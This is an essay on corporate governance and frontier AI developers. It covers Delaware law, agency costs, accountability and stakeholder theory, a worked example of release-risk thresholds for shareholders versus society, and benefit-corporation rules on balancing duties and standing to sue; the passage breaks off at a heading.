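# Corporate governance and AI developers: whether transparency and accountability to stakeholders carry over from ordinary firms

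## How companies are held to account

Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices through which people direct a company and answer for how they have run it. Lawyers and economists developed the subject around large companies with many outside investors, which became prominent in Britain in the nineteenth century and in the United States a little later. They mainly wanted to protect those investors from the people who ran the companies. The developers of today's most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies or parts of companies, so the same kinds of rules and offices apply to them. Arguments about who can restrain these developers mostly use the terms of corporate governance.

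### The parts of a company

Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, anyone can create a corporation for any lawful purpose by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. Delaware's statute is the usual point of reference because most publicly traded American companies have incorporated there. The charter serves as the company's constitution, and the bylaws, which rank below it, cover procedure.

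Shareholders own the company's stock, which gives them a claim on its profits and usually a vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors, not the shareholders, is responsible for running the business. The board normally picks the chief executive and other officers who do the daily work. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a Delaware company whose shareholders tried to dismiss its chief executive by written consent. The court ruled their consent ineffective because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers. Shareholders who want a new chief executive have to persuade the directors or replace them.

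The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires companies to hold an annual shareholder vote to elect directors. If the meeting is more than 30 days overdue, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter sets a different number. The candidates with the most votes win, so a director can be elected without a majority, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* points out; if nobody runs against the board's candidates, a single vote in favor is enough. Between elections, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but they normally need cause if the company staggers its directors' terms so that only some seats come up each year.

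Whoever controls more than half of the votes therefore chooses the board, and through it the managers. They can do this while owning less than half of the stock, because some shares can carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder holds ten shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold ninety shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the stock but casts 100 of the 190 votes, enough to choose every director. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only holders of that class can then remove without cause. Several AI developers have used these two provisions to create their unusual boards.

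Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, with a few technical exceptions, a company can change its charter only if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock then approve it. A class of shareholders whose rights would suffer also gets a separate vote. If the charter requires a larger majority for some decision, removing that requirement takes the same larger majority.

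### Other people's money

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that company directors manage "other peoples' money" and will not watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. Economists now call this the agency problem. It arises when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has their own interests and cannot be watched all the time. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the resulting losses their standard name, agency costs.

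*The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) argues that the right remedy for losses caused by managers depends on the kind of loss. Managers may put in too little effort. They may spend company money on comforts and prestige, or expand the business because they enjoy running a larger one. Or they may take the money, for instance by having the company buy something they own at an inflated price. Owning stock does less to deter taking money than to deter wasteful spending. A manager who owns 2 percent of the company and spends a dollar of its money on a grander office loses two cents as an owner. The office may be worth only a few cents to the manager, so a somewhat larger stake can make the spending unattractive. But a manager who pockets the dollar gains the full dollar and still loses only two cents. No ordinary bonus plan outweighs that gain, which is why Adolf Berle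 and Gardiner Means, who in 1932 documented how little stock top American managers owned, looked to the law.

The law holds companies to account mainly through directors' fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors who breach it. When a director has a personal interest in a deal, Delaware law protects the director from such a suit if informed directors with no stake in the deal approve it in good faith, if informed shareholders with no stake approve it, or if the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders. Disclosure gives shareholders the facts they need to vote or sue, and outside auditors check the accounts that managers prepare.

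Takeover is the harshest of the remedies. When managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and a buyer who expects to do better can acquire a majority of the votes and install a new board. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 companies in the Fortune 500, or 28 percent, lost their independence during the 1980s. The threat works only if enough votes are for sale, so no buyer can force a takeover of the founder's company described above, however low its share price falls.

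Ma and Shleifer draw a more general lesson from the economics of voting rights: shareholders receive dividends because their votes give them power over the board, and creditors get paid because they can push a defaulting firm into bankruptcy. A claim on a company is therefore worth about as much as its holder's power to enforce it. International comparisons fit this theory well. Where the law protects outside investors poorly, controlling owners divert wealth to themselves, few people will buy small stakes, and stock markets stay small. But countries differ in many ways besides their company law, so these comparisons cannot show how much the law alone achieves.

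Ma and Shleifer think law and market pressure together have reduced the agency problem in American companies, though managers still manipulate earnings, cut corners and chase short-term results, sometimes because of the pay schemes that were supposed to align their interests with those of shareholders. Their evidence of success is high profits, high market valuations and shorter tenures for chief executives. These measure how shareholders have fared, and a company could do well on all of them while its neighbors, workers or customers did badly.

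### Accountability as a relationship

Judging whether a company answers to anyone besides its shareholders requires a definition of accountability that does not assume shareholders from the start. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He complains that people use the word for almost any virtue in an organization, and he limits it to a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum, a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

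Each part of the definition matters. An actor that explains itself only when it chooses to is doing public relations. A forum that cannot ask questions has to accept whatever account it is given. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences; Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose it. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot order anyone to do anything, but may get results because parliament can put pressure on the minister responsible.

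On this definition, transparency is only the first step toward accountability. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands, who put detailed reports on individual schools online so that any parent can compare a school with its neighbors. He found little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the written reports. A parent might learn that her son's school teaches mathematics badly but be unable to act on it, because every other school within reach is full and she has no say in who runs this one. Bovens adds that head teachers nevertheless felt increasingly obliged to explain themselves in public. Publicity can put some pressure on a school even when nobody has formal power over it, but the school decides how far to give way.

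Large organizations are harder to hold to account because so many people take part in a decision that outsiders cannot tell who made it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A court can avoid this problem by treating the company as a single actor and fining it, but then the shareholders bear much of the cost. It can instead look for the individuals responsible, which is fairer but much harder.

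### Why lenders came to trust the Crown

Accountability mostly concerns past conduct. People subject to someone else's power also want assurance about what will happen next, so they need to know when to believe a promise. Economists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to believe it, either because breaking it would harm whoever made it or because someone else can prevent them from breaking it.

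*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes the classic historical case, the English Crown's debts. Early in the seventeenth century, the Stuart kings used threats to get loans and repaid them when it suited them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan. The Crown later unilaterally cut the rate to 8 percent and did not repay the lenders until 1628. In 1672 it partly defaulted on a debt of more than £1 million.

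A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay his debts. North and Weingast point to war to explain why this incentive failed. Suppose the Crown owes £100, and good credit would be worth £20 to it in every later year. If the king gives each year a weight δ relative to the year before, that future credit is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today. With δ at 0.9, it is worth £180, so he does better to repay. A king in a desperate war who gives himself an even chance of surviving each year has a δ of about 0.5. Future credit is then worth only £20 to him, so he keeps the £100. Reputation can also fail when the ruler finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend to him on a larger scale.

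The Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, made it harder for the Crown to break its promises to lenders. Parliament alone could now authorize new taxes. It could also veto spending and, for the first time, audit it. The Crown lost the power to dismiss judges at will and the special courts that had enforced its decrees. Two kings had already lost their thrones, so the threat to remove a king who broke the settlement was credible. Parliament also gave the new king enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, which removed much of his motive for defaulting. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s.

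That 14 percent dates from five years after the Revolution, so lenders did not trust the new regime immediately. Historians still argue over how much the settlement contributed to England's later growth. Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, accepts that it made the government's promises more credible but treats larger claims for it as contentious. Only the point about credibility matters here.

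North and Weingast concede that Parliament's motives were no better than the king's. They argue that it did not break promises to lenders as he had because it could not act alone either. The Crown had to propose spending, Parliament had to grant it, and independent judges constrained both. It also helped that Parliament represented wealthy people, the sort who lent money. A veto would not have reassured lenders if its holder stood to profit from a broken promise.

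### From lenders to neighbors

A company can hold power over people who never dealt with it. For example, a factory's board might promise the town downstream that the factory will treat its waste water. Pollution is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and the townspeople have no vote in the company. The board can withdraw the promise at its next meeting, and the shareholders, who could punish the board for that, save money if the treatment plant closes. Writing the promise into the charter would help a little, because the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes would then have to agree to remove it. But both groups are inside the company and may well want the promise removed.

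The managers may keep their word for years because they want the town's goodwill. Keeping it becomes harder when the firm is close to bankruptcy and a rival undercuts it by dumping untreated waste. The managers are then in the same position as the king at war. The town has more reason to trust them if a regulator can withdraw the factory's permit, or if residents hold a contract that a court will enforce.

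This leads to five questions about any mechanism that is supposed to hold a company to account. The first four are adapted from Bovens. They distinguish the people with a right to an account from the people who judge it, because in companies these are often not the same people. For example, anyone can read a listed company's published accounts, but only shareholders can vote on its directors. The fifth question comes from the history of the Crown's debts.

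| Question | Shareholders of a listed company | People living downstream of its factory |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a right to an account? | Shareholders, by law | Residents, only where a law or contract grants it |
| What do they learn? | Audited results and the matters up for a vote | Whatever the law requires or managers volunteer |
| Who judges? | Shareholders at the annual meeting; a court if a director breaches a duty | A regulator or court, if a law covers the harm |
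| What sanction follows? | Removal of directors, damages, takeover | Fines, damages or a lost permit; otherwise bad publicity |
| Who can switch the mechanism off? | For rights in the charter, the board and a majority of votes together | For a voluntary promise, the board; for a law, legislators |

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, put far more people in the townspeople's position. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He cited their datacenters, expertise and possible influence over many millions of users, and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny." *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported his unease at how quickly and accidentally that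 power had gathered in a few hands. A hostile article in The New Republic set his warnings that AI could threaten humanity beside valuations of nearly $1 trillion for Anthropic and $862 billion for OpenAI. These companies promise restraint to a public that mostly owns no shares in them, and they do so during an expensive race, when reputation is least reliable as a check on them. The usual remedies also come only after the damage. A court can award money to a town with a poisoned river, but if the worst of Amodei's warnings came true, there might be no one left to bring a case.

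## To whom an AI developer owes consideration

A factory's managers could owe consideration to the town downstream even if the town has no power over the factory. Whether they do affects what accountability should achieve. A board that answers perfectly to shareholders succeeds if managers owe consideration only to shareholders, but it may fail if they also owe it to the town.

### Profit within the rules

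The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of the narrower view in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run it as they wish. That usually means making as much money as possible while following the rules of their society, both those in law and those in "ethical custom." But the founders of a hospital, for example, may tell its manager to provide care rather than seek a profit.

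Friedman objected to executives who pursue social aims that the owners did not choose. An executive might hold down prices to fight inflation, or cut pollution further than the law or the company's own interest requires. The money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from workers through lower wages. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected governments. The executive may also do it badly, since someone who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation. Friedman said that people who considered pollution and poverty too urgent to leave to slow political processes had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

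A serious objection to leaving AI policy to the consciences of chief executives is that the people affected by their decisions had no part in choosing them. If a chief executive holds back a medical model because he thinks society is not ready for it, patients go without a model that might have helped them.

But Friedman's principle also counts against releasing a dangerous product. He wrote that in an ideal market nobody can coerce anyone else, because people who do not expect to benefit from a deal can stay out of it. People harmed by an AI system they never used could not stay out. His principle therefore depends on somebody, mainly the government, to stop companies from harming outsiders.

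In a 2020 essay for ProMarket, the economist Luigi Zingales wrote that Friedman's doctrine requires companies to face real competition and have no power to shape the rules, the government to deal with externalities, and contracts to cover everything that might happen. Contracts cannot do this, so a failing company hurts workers and suppliers who had no way to insure against its failure. Zingales nevertheless put the burden of proof on Friedman's critics here. Businesses are free to organize as cooperatives or nonprofits, yet most choose to give votes only to shareholders, and even progressive start-ups give their workers stock options without votes. That is some evidence that the ordinary form suits the people who deal with a company, but not that it suits strangers whom the company harms, because they had no part in the choice.

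### What shareholders want besides money

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accepted that Friedman's doctrine would be right, even when companies do some harm to strangers, if either of two conditions held. The first is that the law makes companies pay for the harm, so that managers who seek profit will avoid it. The second is that the harm is separable from the activity that earns the profit, so that shareholders who care about it can use their dividends to repair the damage. Hart and Zingales doubted that either condition usually holds.

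They agreed with him that managers should serve shareholders. But shareholders are ordinary people who buy electric cars and free-range chicken for partly moral reasons. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company she owns to do the same. Charity is a special case, because a dollar does as much good coming from a shareholder as from the company. Most harms are different. Walmart, for example, sold high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who dislike this could spend their dividends on gun control, but it may be far more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines.

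Hart and Zingales illustrate this with a simple model. A company can use a clean method that earns $100 and does no damage, or a dirty one that earns $150 and does $60 of damage to other people. The clean method is better for society because the dirty one yields only $90 after subtracting the damage. A shareholder who cares only about money still votes for the dirty method. Suppose instead that she gives other people's losses a weight of λ, where 1 means that they matter as much as her own. She then votes for the clean method if 60λ is greater than the $50 of lost profit, so λ must exceed 5/6. In general, λ must exceed the extra profit from the dirty method divided by the damage it does.

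The model assumes that people take responsibility for harm when they have to vote on it, even though they will happily hold shares in a company that causes it without asking them. Hart and Zingales cited a field experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser was coming. People who behave like this have moral concerns but prefer to avoid being asked to act on them. Hart and Zingales therefore wanted companies to poll their shareholders on major moral questions. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, pointed to a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for changes that may lower a company's market value. So at least some shareholders have such concerns and will act on them.

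### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Large companies often escape liability for the harm they cause. Zingales's ProMarket essay describes how DuPont decided in 1984 to dump toxic waste in the Ohio River and got away with it for more than thirty years. The company won over regulators, hid the danger of the substance and helped write rules that shielded it from liability. Zingales thought this was typical of very large companies, though a single case cannot establish that. AI developers probably share one of DuPont's advantages, because a company that makes something new usually knows more about its dangers than the officials who regulate it.

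Because of limited liability, the law would fall short even if regulators and courts did their jobs perfectly. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much harm their company does. Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves by charging more or demanding security, but strangers whom the company injures cannot. Zingales called shareholders' protection from these strangers' claims the corporation's "original sin."

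An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer worth $900 billion, close to recent valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, can release a new model early and earn its shareholders another $20 billion, which they would keep whatever happened. Early release would carry a 0.5 percent chance of causing $20 trillion in harm, a risk that waiting would remove. In that disaster, the victims' claims would take everything the company owned and its shares would become worthless. The shareholders' expected loss is 0.5 percent of $900 billion, or $4.5 billion, while society's is 0.5 percent of $20 trillion, or $100 billion. A manager should therefore release the model if the duty is only to shareholders' wealth, but wait if it is to everyone.

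Early release is worthwhile for shareholders if the chance of disaster is below about 2.2 percent, but for society only if it is below 0.1 percent. Above 2.2 percent, the manager's duties to shareholders and to society both require waiting, and below 0.1 percent, both favor release. Most of the argument is therefore about risks between those two levels, which a company would accept even though they are too high for everyone else.

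No court could close this gap afterwards, because the harm would be 22 times the company's value. If the victims could not prove what caused their losses, the shareholders would lose even less than $4.5 billion. A tax on the risk, payable before release, would work better in principle. Economists have long favored such taxes for pollution, but Zingales noted that even the most liberal American states had rejected a carbon tax. A tax on AI risk would also require someone to estimate the 0.5 percent, which is much harder than measuring emissions.

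The other defense of Friedman, that people can repair the damage later, works for some of the harm AI does but is weakest for the harms that worry people most. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, lists concerns that range from copyright, privacy and biased decisions to terrorism and the loss of human control over very capable systems. A developer that used an author's book without permission can pay the author later. But shareholders cannot use their dividends to undo deaths from an attack that someone planned with a model's help. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because other people then have copies.

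Shareholders who give even modest weight to outsiders' losses might vote to delay release. In the example, the company's assets would cover $4.5 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm, and outsiders would bear the other $95.5 billion. The shareholders' net gain from early release is $15.5 billion. By Hart and Zingales's rule, they would give up that gain if they counted outsiders' losses at more than about 16 percent of their own, compared with 83 percent in the pollution example. Preventing the harm takes less altruism when outsiders' losses are larger relative to the shareholders' gain, provided that somebody asks the shareholders and tells them the odds.

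### Shareholders who own everything else too

Some shareholders also have a selfish reason to wait. Hart and Zingales reported that institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 16 percent of American public stock when Friedman wrote and 60 percent by 2017. People who save through such funds often own a little of almost every large company. Suppose that such investors own the whole developer, and that $4 trillion of the harm would fall on the other companies in their funds. This adds $20 billion to their expected loss, so early release is no longer profitable for them.

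| Whose money | Gain from early release | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who own only the developer | $20 billion | $4.5 billion | +$15.5 billion |
| Shareholders who also own the rest of the stock market | $20 billion | $24.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| Everyone | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |

The balance changes sign when other companies bear $3.1 trillion of the harm, or about 15 percent of the total. Diversified investors also have less reason to want one developer to beat another, because they would gain nothing if the $20 billion came out of the profits of a rival they also owned.

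The ProMarket essay reports a stronger result, from a model that Zingales built with Eleonora Broccardo and Hart. If the investors who hold most of the wealth are well diversified and even slightly altruistic, they will vote as a benevolent planner would. This result is about voting, so it helps only where diversified investors have enough votes and a chance to use them. Founders and early employees may have most of their fortunes in a single company, which puts them in the first row of the table. Hart and Zingales acknowledged that common ownership also has a drawback, since managers who serve investors with stakes in every competitor may stop competing on price.

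The value of a stock portfolio is a poor measure of human welfare. It might hardly change if a disaster killed a million people who owned no shares and worked for no listed company.

### How far "stakeholder" stretches

On the shareholder view, even in Hart and Zingales's generous version, losses to outsiders count only if they hurt shareholders financially or trouble their consciences. The main alternative starts with the outsiders. Freeman and Reed (1983) wrote that the special standing of shareholders had long been accepted as gospel, and Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by" what a company is trying to achieve.

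Most of the book is advice on running a business, though readers often take it as the moral answer to Friedman. It opens with an imagined executive whose calendar for the next two weeks includes hearings on a plant-closing law, a protest about air pollution, a meeting with a union and a talk to consumer groups. Freeman wanted to help such people cope. He was more confident in telling managers to consider stakeholders if they wanted to be effective than in telling them that they morally ought to. He wrote that some companies even have to count terrorist groups as stakeholders, because terrorists can disrupt their operations.

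Managers who follow this advice will attend to people according to their power. Freeman accepted that in practice managers must be willing to ignore groups that have little or no impact on the company at the time. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) explained that the original idea covered groups that could affect the firm, or that the firm affected and that could "reciprocate." That definition includes a gang of hackers but excludes a child born in 2060, who can do neither. He left the question of which stakeholders have a legitimate claim to later work with the sociologist William Evan, in which they explored the idea that managers have a fiduciary relationship to all stakeholders. By 2004 he had abandoned the Kantian style of those papers, but he had come to think that ethics mattered far more to the subject than he had first supposed.

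Ethically, a company owes consideration to the people it affects, and an AI developer affects a great many people who cannot influence it in return. Paying users can cancel their subscriptions, and skilled employees, who are hard to replace, can leave. But a translator whose clients switch to a model has no dealings with the developer, and the victims of an attack that someone planned with a model's help may never have heard of it. The developer also affects future people, who cannot yet buy, sue, vote or protest.

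The stakeholders with the most power may not use it to protect the others. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees, suppliers and others with large stakes in an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they push OpenAI and Anthropic toward profit even where the formal structure restrains ordinary shareholders. Employees with valuable stock are clearly stakeholders, but in the invented example they gain from early release.

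If managers count harm to future people, it can outweigh every other consideration. The $20 trillion in the example is a fixed sum, but a disaster that permanently impoverished humanity would harm every later generation. Unless a manager heavily discounts those losses, even a tiny chance of such a disaster outweighs any ordinary profit. Applied literally, this reasoning would rule out almost anything for which someone could imagine a catastrophic outcome. Anyone who wants managers to consider future people therefore has to say how strong the evidence of a danger must be before managers act on it.

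### The cost of waiting

People whom AI would help are stakeholders too. A patient who would live if a model found a treatment this year has as much at stake as someone the model might harm, and is just as unlikely to own shares or sit on the board. The example so far counts only the company's profit as a benefit. If early release also gave users more than $80 billion in value beyond what they paid, it would be the right choice for society as well as for the shareholders.

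Only the benefits of having the model sooner belong in this sum, because the rest will arrive anyway if the company waits. People who would die in the meantime, however, would never receive those later benefits. The case for caution also depends on what a developer would do with the time. The example assumed that waiting would remove the whole risk. If several months of extra testing cut the chance of disaster only from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, they would prevent $20 billion in expected harm, the same amount the shareholders gave up, and any loss to users would make the delay a mistake.

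It also depends on the developer's rivals. Hart and Zingales considered a company whose competitor already uses a dirty method. If the company stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the competitor, which may then do more damage than the company would have done. In the AI example, suppose that if the first developer waited, a rival would take the market and the $20 billion with a model that carried a 1 percent chance of the same disaster. Society would then be $180 billion worse off in expectation, compared with $80 billion worse off if the first developer went ahead.

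A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use this argument to justify racing them, and its rivals can believe the same about themselves. The argument is much weaker when the developers are equally careful. If the rival's model were just as dangerous and 90 percent likely to appear, waiting would still save society an expected $8 billion. Hart and Zingales left open whether it is morally acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

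### Answering to everyone

A manager who has to weigh shareholders against patients, translators and future generations can defend almost any decision. Jensen (2010), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that a company needs a single objective because nobody can maximize two things at once. An executive can claim to have released a model early for the patients or held it back for the public, and can give the same reason if profits then fall. A board or court that wanted to hold the executive to account would have no standard by which to judge that explanation. Hart and Zingales had a similar worry about their own proposal, that managers might pass off self-interest as ethics.

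Freeman replied that the conflict is mostly imaginary. He wrote in 2004 that shareholders are stakeholders too, and that all the groups' interests have to move in roughly the same direction over time if the business is to last. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, added that managers should say clearly what value they create and what brings their main stakeholders together. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in a reply of the same title, objected that the paper criticized the shareholder view without offering an alternative theory that evidence could support.

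Freeman's answer is convincing for employees, customers and suppliers, since a company that keeps cheating them will lose them. It does not help in the invented example, where the shareholders gain $15.5 billion by exposing outsiders to an expected loss of $95.5 billion, and after a disaster there may be no company left to compensate them.

Jensen's argument, on the other hand, is weaker than it first appears. He held that pursuing market value is best for society "in the absence of externalities and monopoly," and the dispute about AI is largely about externalities. A firm's need for a single objective also does not determine what that objective should be. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders choose it by voting, perhaps on proposals backed by holders of 5 percent of the shares. They conceded that if shareholders' moral views differ too much, voting may produce no coherent ranking, and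 market value may be the best available goal. For companies powerful enough to shape markets or laws, Zingales's ProMarket essay proposes a separate fiduciary duty to society, with directors personally liable for breaking it. He preferred this to telling directors to balance everyone's interests, which he thought would let them do as they liked.

Limiting the pursuit of profit avoids the problem of many masters better than balancing profit against other interests does. Friedman's managers already maximize profit subject to the law, and nobody thinks this gives them two objectives. A developer could likewise pursue profit under a rule against releasing any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the point in the example at which early release stops being a net benefit to society. The executive would still have a single goal, and an outsider could tell when the company had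 broken the rule, as long as somebody other than the executive estimated the risk.

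## What the law requires directors to weigh

A developer that refused to release any model with more than a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would sometimes give up shareholder profits. American law usually gives directors room to do this, but how much depends on the kind of company they run and how candidly they explain their reasons.

### Ford's cars and craigslist's advertisements

In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, stopped paying special dividends, although the company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent of the company and had begun making cars of their own, sued. Ford gave the impression that the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public, though he could have argued that cheaper cars would sell in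 larger numbers. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's supreme court ruled that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford build the plant, because "judges are not business experts."

Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view of shareholders' rights in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned about 28 percent of craigslist, a classified ads website. Its other owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, ran the site as a community service and charged for very few ads. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a poison pill, a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service, even after their deaths. The court struck the pill down, reasoning that Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen to form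 a for-profit company and therefore had to promote its value for its stockholders.

These cases restrict directors less than the quotations suggest. Ford built his plant, and craigslist kept giving away most of its advertisements, a policy eBay had not asked the court to change. In both cases, people who controlled a company had hurt a large minority shareholder and then told a judge they did it to benefit someone else, an explanation that a well-advised board would not volunteer.

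### Why judges seldom interfere

Directors' main protection is the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption loses unless no rational purpose could explain the decision. Judges defer partly because they know less about business than directors do, and partly because a reasonable risk can look reckless once it has gone wrong.

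An Illinois court showed how far this deference can go in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). The Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team without floodlights at their home ground, and a shareholder complained that the team was losing money by refusing to play at night. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the team, allegedly considered baseball a daytime sport and worried that night games would harm the neighborhood. The judges dismissed the case, reasoning that a declining neighborhood might keep fans away and reduce the value of the ballpark. Wrigley seems to have cared about outsiders much as Ford did, but this time the court itself explained how shareholders might benefit.

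The rule does not protect directors who have a personal stake in a decision or who fail to inform themselves. Delaware's courts also examine takeover defenses more closely, which is why the poison pill failed. When directors sell control of an ordinary company for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. In other cases, directors can usually favor workers, neighbors or the public if they can describe this as good for the company in the long run. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) concluded in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that safety-minded managers have significant leeway, although law and custom still push them toward profit.

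More than thirty states, though not Delaware, have passed constituency statutes, which generally let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many other states followed during that decade's wave of hostile takeovers. Most of these laws don't require directors to consider these groups, and they don't give the groups a right to sue.

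### The benefit corporation

In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit. Sections 362 and 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

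A PBC's directors must give other people's losses some weight (λ in the earlier pollution model), but the statute does not specify how much. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires either.

Section 365(b) makes the duty easy to satisfy. A balancing decision passes if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This standard is close to the business judgment rule. Its main effect is to let a PBC's directors openly accept lower profits for the public's sake, which removes the problem Newmark and Buckmaster faced. The directors can also give profit most of the weight, as long as a sensible person could approve.

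Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is harmed by the company's conduct. A translator who loses work to an AI model is one of the people whose interests Anthropic's directors must balance, but the translator cannot sue them for doing it badly.

Section 365(c) protects directors further. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, so a director with a large stake can vote on an early release and still count as disinterested. A director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder who sues successfully would usually obtain an order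 to change course rather than damages from the directors.

### What it costs to sue

In an ordinary corporation, a shareholder with a single share can sue on the company's behalf. To enforce a PBC's balancing requirement under Section 367, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of stock.

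The difference is great for a large AI developer such as Anthropic, which listed on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two percent of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, 15,000 times the $2 million alternative, and only the largest investors could assemble that much.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold some shares at about $90 each on November 27 (Rao, 2026, *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership*). At that price, the $2 million of stock needed to bring a case is about 22,200 shares, or roughly 0.0001 percent of the company, so 223 people with 100 shares each could sue together. Under the law, the number of shares needed depends on their price on the day the suit begins. Trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and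 at that price about 17,900 shares would have been enough.

Going public usually exposes a company to more pressure for profit, but here it also made it possible for a modest charity to enforce the public side of the balance. The charity would have to own its shares before the decision it objected to, because shareholders can generally sue on a company's behalf only over events from the time they held stock. It would also have to win under the test in section 365(b), which is lenient toward directors. Investors who wanted more profit could use the same right to sue.

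OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the 2 percent rule applies. At a valuation of $862 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. Latsonas reports that Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, each hold more than a quarter of the company, while employees and other investors share the remaining 47 percent. Shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation would probably have to combine their holdings to bring a balancing claim. If OpenAI goes public, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

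### Giving up the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware required a supermajority vote for this until legislators removed the requirement in 2020. By default, the ordinary procedure for changing a charter is now enough. At OpenAI, the Foundation must also approve any change to the charter article containing the company's mission.

xAI gave up benefit status altogether. Elon Musk had founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. It had not publicized the change, which came while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own mission. The episode does not prove that xAI became less careful, since the old status may never have restrained it. But it does show that the people who control a company can discard a commitment of this kind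 without asking the public it was supposed to benefit.

### Two charters

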